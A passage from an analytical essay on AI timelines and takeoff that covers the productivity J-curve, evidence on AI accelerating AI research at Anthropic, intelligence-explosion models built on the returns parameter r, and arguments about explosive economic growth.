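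The comparison with electricity suggests that AI's largest gains could arrive well after the technology itself, but it is a poor guide to how long the delay will be, partly because it is only one example. Firms can use AI over the internet on computers they already own, without constructing new buildings, but they may still need years to change jobs, rules and habits.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea into a theory of how productivity is mismeasured in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, a firm must also invest in training, data, redesigned procedures and the like. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this work but mostly don't count the results as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the investment pays off and measured productivity rises steeply, partly because the statistics include the extra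 output but not the uncounted assets that helped produce it.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 employees each normally make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making products and reorganise the business around AI.

| | Before | While reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making products | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Units sold per year | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Measured output per employee | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
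| Output per employee, counting the reorganisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 22%. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as output, productivity would stay flat and then rise by 10%. A graph of the measured series is shaped roughly like the letter J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that correcting for unrecorded investments linked to computer hardware and software would have raised the level of American TFP in 2017 by 15.9%. The estimate uses stock prices to infer the size of these investments, so it depends on whether investors valued the firms correctly.

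The J-curve makes it reasonable to expect larger effects from AI later, but it is weak evidence that they will come. A technology that never becomes very useful would also start with high spending and little measured gain. American productivity growth in 2024–26 doesn't clearly show either the J-curve's initial dip or its later rise.

### A test for an automation revolution

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked for signs of a sharp change in the jobs themselves. They collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American jobs were between 1999 and 2019, and tested which of 251 job features, such as the importance of repeating the same task, predicted the level of automation. If a new kind of automation had arrived, different features should have become good predictors.

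The job features that best predicted automation stayed the same throughout the period. The top 25 together explained about 55% of the differences in how automated jobs were, and they were consistent with automation by traditional machinery and software. Jobs did become somewhat more automated, because their features changed in ways that made the jobs easier to automate. Increases in automation predicted neither lower pay nor lower employment.

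This is good evidence that AI did not revolutionize the American workplace in the first years of the AI wave, from 2012 to 2019. The data end before chatbots came into wide use. The test is worth repeating with newer data, because language models are strongest at writing and programming, which earlier automation affected less.

### AI's contribution to AI research

Anthropic has rated its own research in a similar way. In September 2026, it published monthly ratings for 378 kinds of work involved in making its models, from designing experiments to repairing a failed training run. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At the second-highest level, "AI leads", a person makes a broad request and approves the result, while AI does most of the work in between. Globaia reports that the share of work at this level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and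 26% in August. None of the work was fully automated.

Anthropic published these figures about itself and used its own model, Claude, to produce the ratings. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, which suggests that the levels are hard to apply consistently. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35.

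Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. By October, employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also considered this very weak evidence, because the answers came from informal polls and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

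METR then examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff members. In its November report, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as many.

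METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI, mostly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Contributing 80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, would mean that AI by itself made progress $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, times as fast.

The doubling may be partly specific to Anthropic. When METR added other companies' models, it found a 1.4-fold increase instead. Epoch's public index shows a similar change, from 14 points a year to about 19. The 1.4 figure is the better estimate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, because some of its later progress was then catching up, but it is too low if rivals had trained their earlier models more heavily for these benchmarks.

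The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the released models alone could fit a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders can't check the unreleased ones, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster.

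Faster research makes AI progress sustain its own acceleration only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even though later improvements may be harder to find. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that this feedback was not yet self-sustaining. The November results fit a self-sustaining loop and a one-time jump to a faster pace equally well. If Anthropic's models continue to gain about 29 points a year, a one-time jump would be the better explanation, whereas a further rise in the rate would favour a loop.

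## What the record implies for AI timelines and sudden change

People have drawn at least four conclusions about AI from the history of technology. Ray Kurzweil dates human-level AI by extending past trends. Robert Gordon and Magnus Vinding expect gradual change because growth has slowed. I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that AI able to improve AI would break with past trends, whichever way they were heading. Tom Davidson argues that AI could restart the acceleration that ended around 1970.

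### Dating AI from the trend in computing

Kurzweil's forecast assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper at a predictable rate, that we know roughly how much computation the human brain does, and that the right software will exist by the time hardware as powerful as the brain is affordable. If all three assumptions hold, we can predict the date of human-level AI by extrapolating the price of computing.

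Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, gives very little weight to forecasts that compare computing power with the brain's. One method, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour. Other versions put the date at around 2019, between 2027 and 2055, or between 2042 and 2087. Estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude.

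This uncertainty matters more when computing improves slowly. A thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain equals ten doublings, which would take about 11 years at the pace of 1995–2006 but 25 years at the slower pace of graphics processors since then. The slowdown in computing should therefore push these forecasts later and widen their range. Slower growth in the rest of the economy hardly affects them, because they depend on a single technology.

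The premise about software is weaker still. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had talked to expected software to be the main obstacle. He noted that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for years, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors and found its own energy. Later experience partly supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could translate and write working code. But this doesn't show how much computing human-level AI needs.

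Yudkowsky raised a different problem when he met Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, at the pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once such powerful machines existed. Kurzweil replied that those machines would keep Moore's law going, and suggested that further progress might get harder as fast as the machines got better at it.

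Yudkowsky saw no reason why progress should keep the same pace after human-level AI as before it. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the engineers themselves run on computers, the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't take this figure literally. But his objection seems right: a trend that human engineers produced can help date the arrival of human-level AI, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

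### Expecting gradual change because growth has slowed

Gordon's case for gradual change starts from his claims that the great inventions could happen only once and that computers raised productivity growth only briefly. If AI resembles earlier information technology, its effects will also be modest. This conclusion depends on the resemblance, which is a reasonable starting assumption, but the slowdown after 1970 can't show that it holds.

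Vinding gives different reasons. He argues that human thinking is only one of many constraints on growth, along with energy, materials and the machines we use to make other machines. For decades, computers have been far better than people at some mental tasks, such as arithmetic, and they do more and more of the design work for new technology. Yet the world economy's growth rate has fallen. If human thinking had been the main constraint, he reasons, growth should have risen. He adds that many machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors and hydroelectric plants, for example, are already around 90% efficient.

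Vinding considers each of these observations weak evidence but finds them fairly compelling together. Together they are probably weaker evidence than he thinks, because some of them overlap. Slower growth in world output and slower growth in energy use, for example, are largely the same fact. Another explanation for why computers have done so little for growth also has different implications for AI.

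### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti explain the slow gains from automation with a model of "weak links". Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another. In a simple version, AI multiplies the amount of automated work by $x$, while the amount of all other work stays the same. Output is then multiplied by:

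$$Y = \left[c\,x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-c)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $c$ is the share of work that AI automates, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If $\sigma$ is below 1, output has a ceiling even when AI does an unlimited amount of the automated work.

| Share of work automated | Highest possible output if σ = 0.25 | Highest possible output if σ = 0.5 |
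|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times |

Weak links can explain why enormous improvements in computing had little effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links would also make any acceleration from AI gradual. But the model also undermines Vinding's inference. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling tenfold, as much as automating the first 90%. If AI did all the work, the ceiling would disappear. Slow growth during partial automation is therefore weak evidence about what would follow full automation.

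The ceilings in the table are also somewhat too low, because people can move to the tasks that remain. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the tasks in AI research, human researchers could put about 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

### An explosion that doesn't depend on the past

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. The machines it designed could then design even better ones, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument does not depend on whether technology has been speeding up or slowing down.

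Yudkowsky accepts Good's conclusion as a serious possibility, although he doubts that technological change has accelerated. In 2013 he called it "extremely questionable" whether the world changed more in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970, even though the number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years. He suspected that each new researcher dilutes the contribution of the others.

He thinks AI could be different because people have had essentially the same brains throughout recorded history. Inventors could use their discoveries to make better tools but not to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could do both. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also separated the two questions in a 2012 survey of the arguments. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that AI progress would speed up.

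Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, as an example of how a trend can break. The reaction depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. While $k$ was below 1, pulling out a control rod made the neutron level rise and then plateau. At a $k$ of 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Fermi predicted this change because he understood the reaction, but someone extrapolating only from the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

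If AI research has a similar threshold, this is a sound reason not to rely on past trends, but it doesn't show that AI would cross that threshold. Good assumed that each machine would be enough of an improvement to bring the next one quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this premise explicitly, writing that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

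In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that Chalmers supports this premise with a single example, the gap between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Turing worked when computing was new and the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success doesn't show that returns would stay high. The example also concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, since people more intelligent than Turing did not design computers. Both objections are convincing. To know whether an explosion is likely, we need to measure how quickly AI research gets harder.

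### How much research each doubling takes

Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could make AI progress keep speeding up if AI could do all AI research and the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. They define software as everything except hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling requires more than twice as much research as the one before.

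Eth and Davidson summarise this with $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. One doubling of software takes $1/r$ doublings of total research, so each software doubling requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last. The number of AI researchers has also doubled in the meantime, so:

$$\frac{\text{next doubling time}}{\text{last doubling time}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

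The table shows the result if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Each doubling time divided by the last | First five doublings, in days | Months to improve 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 30, 61, 122, 243, 487 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 2.4 |

When $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up until $r$ falls. Progress slows down when $r$ is below 1, but it can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took three days and $r$ were 0.9, there would be about 30 doublings in the first year, or roughly five years of progress at the 2025 pace.

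### Estimates of r

We can estimate $r$ before AI does the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of total research effort. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collect come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.6 |
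| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the field most relevant to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. Algorithms improved by a median of 28% a year, and Eth and Davidson divide this by 7%, the approximate yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Few programmers work on improving basic algorithms, so growth in these jobs and degrees could be a poor measure of growth in research effort.

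Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data miss. They suggest that techniques for improving a model after its main training could double $r$, and that new abilities, as opposed to greater efficiency, might double it again, giving a best guess of about 1 to 4. They cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, while AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips would not. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if people don't deliberately slow it down.

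These adjustments affect the conclusion more than the data do. If we halve the estimate for image recognition to account for fixed hardware, $r$ is 0.7 and progress fizzles. If we also double it to account for missing improvements, $r$ is 1.4 and progress explodes. The evidence therefore supports taking the possibility of an explosion seriously, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

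The estimates do show why the general record is a poor guide to this question. In the earlier model where ideas get harder to find, $r$ equals $1/\beta$, which is about 5 for computer chips but only about a third for the whole economy. Software probably lies in between, so neither the success of Moore's law nor the slowdown in productivity answers the question.

### Experiments and training time

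A fixed supply of chips could limit AI research no matter how many researchers there are. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if researchers can learn what they need only from models near the largest size, those models may grow as fast as efficiency improves, and the same chips could not run any more experiments than before.

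Training a leading model can also take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into 8 months. But gains used to shorten training can't also go into better models, so progress would speed up less than the table suggests. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from fully automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

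### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the stronger claim that AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take 20 years. In the model above, ten doublings of software would take about six months if $r$ were 1.2 and the first doubling took a month. But $r$ would have to stay above 1 throughout, and no existing data show whether it would.

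He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Approvals of new drugs, for example, fell from more than 40 per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad says that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but $r$ already accounts for the decline. Every row of the table assumes that research gets harder, and progress still accelerates if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. His argument is better evidence that $r$ will eventually fall below 1 than that it starts below 1.

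A similar answer applies to physical limits. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Eth and Davidson agree that $r$ must eventually fall to zero, but they think the limit could be far away. They estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, whereas companies were using nearly 10²⁶ to train leading AI systems by early 2025. This suggests that AI could learn far more efficiently than it does, though the comparison relies on the same kind of uncertain brain estimates that weaken Kurzweil's forecast.

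Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. As with coding and software releases, the steps that AI can't speed up limit the whole process, and Thorstad argues that one such step would be enough to slow self-improvement. He is probably right about hardware, which requires mines, factories and power stations. Software can be improved without building more of these, but the experiments require computing power, which is why Eth and Davidson cut their estimate.

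Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In Go, weather prediction and protein folding, as in chess, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains, though how large these gains look depends on the scale used to measure performance.

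Thorstad says that believers in an intelligence explosion must explain which scale they mean. Eth and Davidson count an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. This answers that objection, but most of their data concern efficiency, so they still have to guess how much new abilities help research.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Nick Bostrom, who models the rate of AI progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom describes several ways in which improvement might be easy, such as training an AI on a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. His objections show that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom did not prove that an intelligence explosion would happen, but they don't show that one is unlikely, because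 he doesn't estimate whether returns are above or below the threshold.

### Restoring the link between output and ideas

Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could accelerate growth across the whole economy by restoring an old feedback loop. More output used to lead to more people and more ideas, which raised output again, until richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace human workers and researchers, investors could use extra output to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

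On this view, the end of acceleration around 1970 isn't evidence against a future explosion, because the theory explains why acceleration ended. But the argument relies on larger populations having produced more ideas, and the evidence for this before 1500 is doubtful. The theory does fit the slower growth of the past half century reasonably well.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when the loop would be strong enough. Research alone wouldn't make it strong enough, since $r$ for the whole economy is only about a third, but output can also buy more machines and AI workers. Suppose investors double the total invested in machines, AI workers and research. The extra machines and workers double output, and the extra research raises productivity by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26, so output rises about 2.5-fold in total. Because output grows by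 more than the investment did, each round of growth funds a larger one.

With a fixed number of human workers, the same investment would raise output much less. If capital's share of income is 0.3, doubling the machines multiplies output by only $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23. Multiplying by 1.26 for better technology gives about 1.55, so growth would slow. The difference comes from whether investment can produce more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would accelerate even if doubling machines and AI workers raised output by only about 60%.

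They add that growth could become explosive without any further improvement in technology. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. Using a common estimate of the brain's computation, they calculate that hardware able to do one worker's job would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers and machines.

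This argument is more fragile. If AI needed ten times as much computing, people in the same model would have to save their entire output. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which is about $100,000 for an industrial robot that does a job such as spot welding.

Rapid automation could also cause a temporary burst of growth, but even a very large total gain could come gradually. If AI tripled output in four years, growth would average more than 30% a year. If it took twenty years, growth would average less than 6% a year.

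### How serious the objections to explosive growth are

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections, including production bottlenecks and people's preference for human-made services, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They say many of the objections involve something that would slow growth but include no calculation of how much. That criticism is fair, because a constraint that limits output to ten times its present level would still allow several years of explosive growth.

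They take regulation more seriously. Governments could restrict AI enough to prevent explosive growth, but countries with strong reasons to use AI would generally have to keep cooperating even as training it keeps getting cheaper. They are also unsure about physical bottlenecks, the economic value of superhuman abilities and how quickly firms could automate. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and warn that this estimate applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

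Davidson was more cautious in 2021. He gave explosive growth by 2100 more than a 10% chance, and a slowdown in which the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so about a 40% chance. The loop-restoration argument seems strong enough to reject a forecast that simply extends recent growth, but not to make explosive growth the most likely outcome. The argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every task, including physical ones, and weak links could delay that for a long time.

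### Arrival, takeoff and economic growth

The historical record has different implications for when powerful AI arrives, how fast it improves afterwards and how much it changes the economy. Slow productivity growth matters little for the arrival date. If spending on AI started at 1% of world output and doubled every year, it would reach 10% in about three and a half years whether the economy grew 2% or 4% a year. The falling cost of computing and the growing difficulty of research matter much more, because they determine how much progress that spending buys.

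The speed of takeoff depends mainly on $r$ and on the supply of computing power. Eth and Davidson argue that if AI automates research soon, the easiest improvements are less likely to have run out, so $r$ is more likely to be above 1. Early arrival would therefore make a fast takeoff more likely.

The speed of an AI takeoff doesn't determine what happens to the economy. AI software could improve a thousandfold in a year while factories, laboratories and regulators kept economic growth modest. Growth could also become explosive later, even if software progress stalled, as people built more chips and AI workers. The loop-restoration argument doesn't require $r$ for software to be above 1.

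### How forecasters use the record

In 2015, Muehlhauser found that forecasts of human-level AI relied mainly on surveys of experts and trends in hardware. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the hundred most-cited AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. This roughly agreed with the hardware forecasts, but Muehlhauser pointed out that the experts probably knew of those forecasts and might have been influenced by them. His own 70% range for the arrival of human-level AI was 10 to 120 years.

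More recent work uses narrower parts of the record. METR and Epoch AI track the abilities of AI models directly. Eth and Davidson use the history of algorithms and the number of people improving them, while Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu use theories of long-run economic growth. None of these approaches depends on technology as a whole having sped up since 1970.

Tracking AI directly avoids guessing how much computing a brain does, but it has the weakness Yudkowsky saw in Kurzweil's chart. Human researchers produced most of the trend, so it could speed up as AI takes over their work. It could also slow down if spending on computing grows more slowly.

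It isn't clear how much this evidence changes people's minds. Muehlhauser reported that forecasters rarely explained their reasoning in enough detail to show why they disagreed. When he persuaded someone to change one part of their reasoning, such as how to extrapolate from earlier AI progress, their overall forecast rarely moved. He suspected that their forecast had never depended on the reasons they discussed, and that the same might be true of his own forecast.
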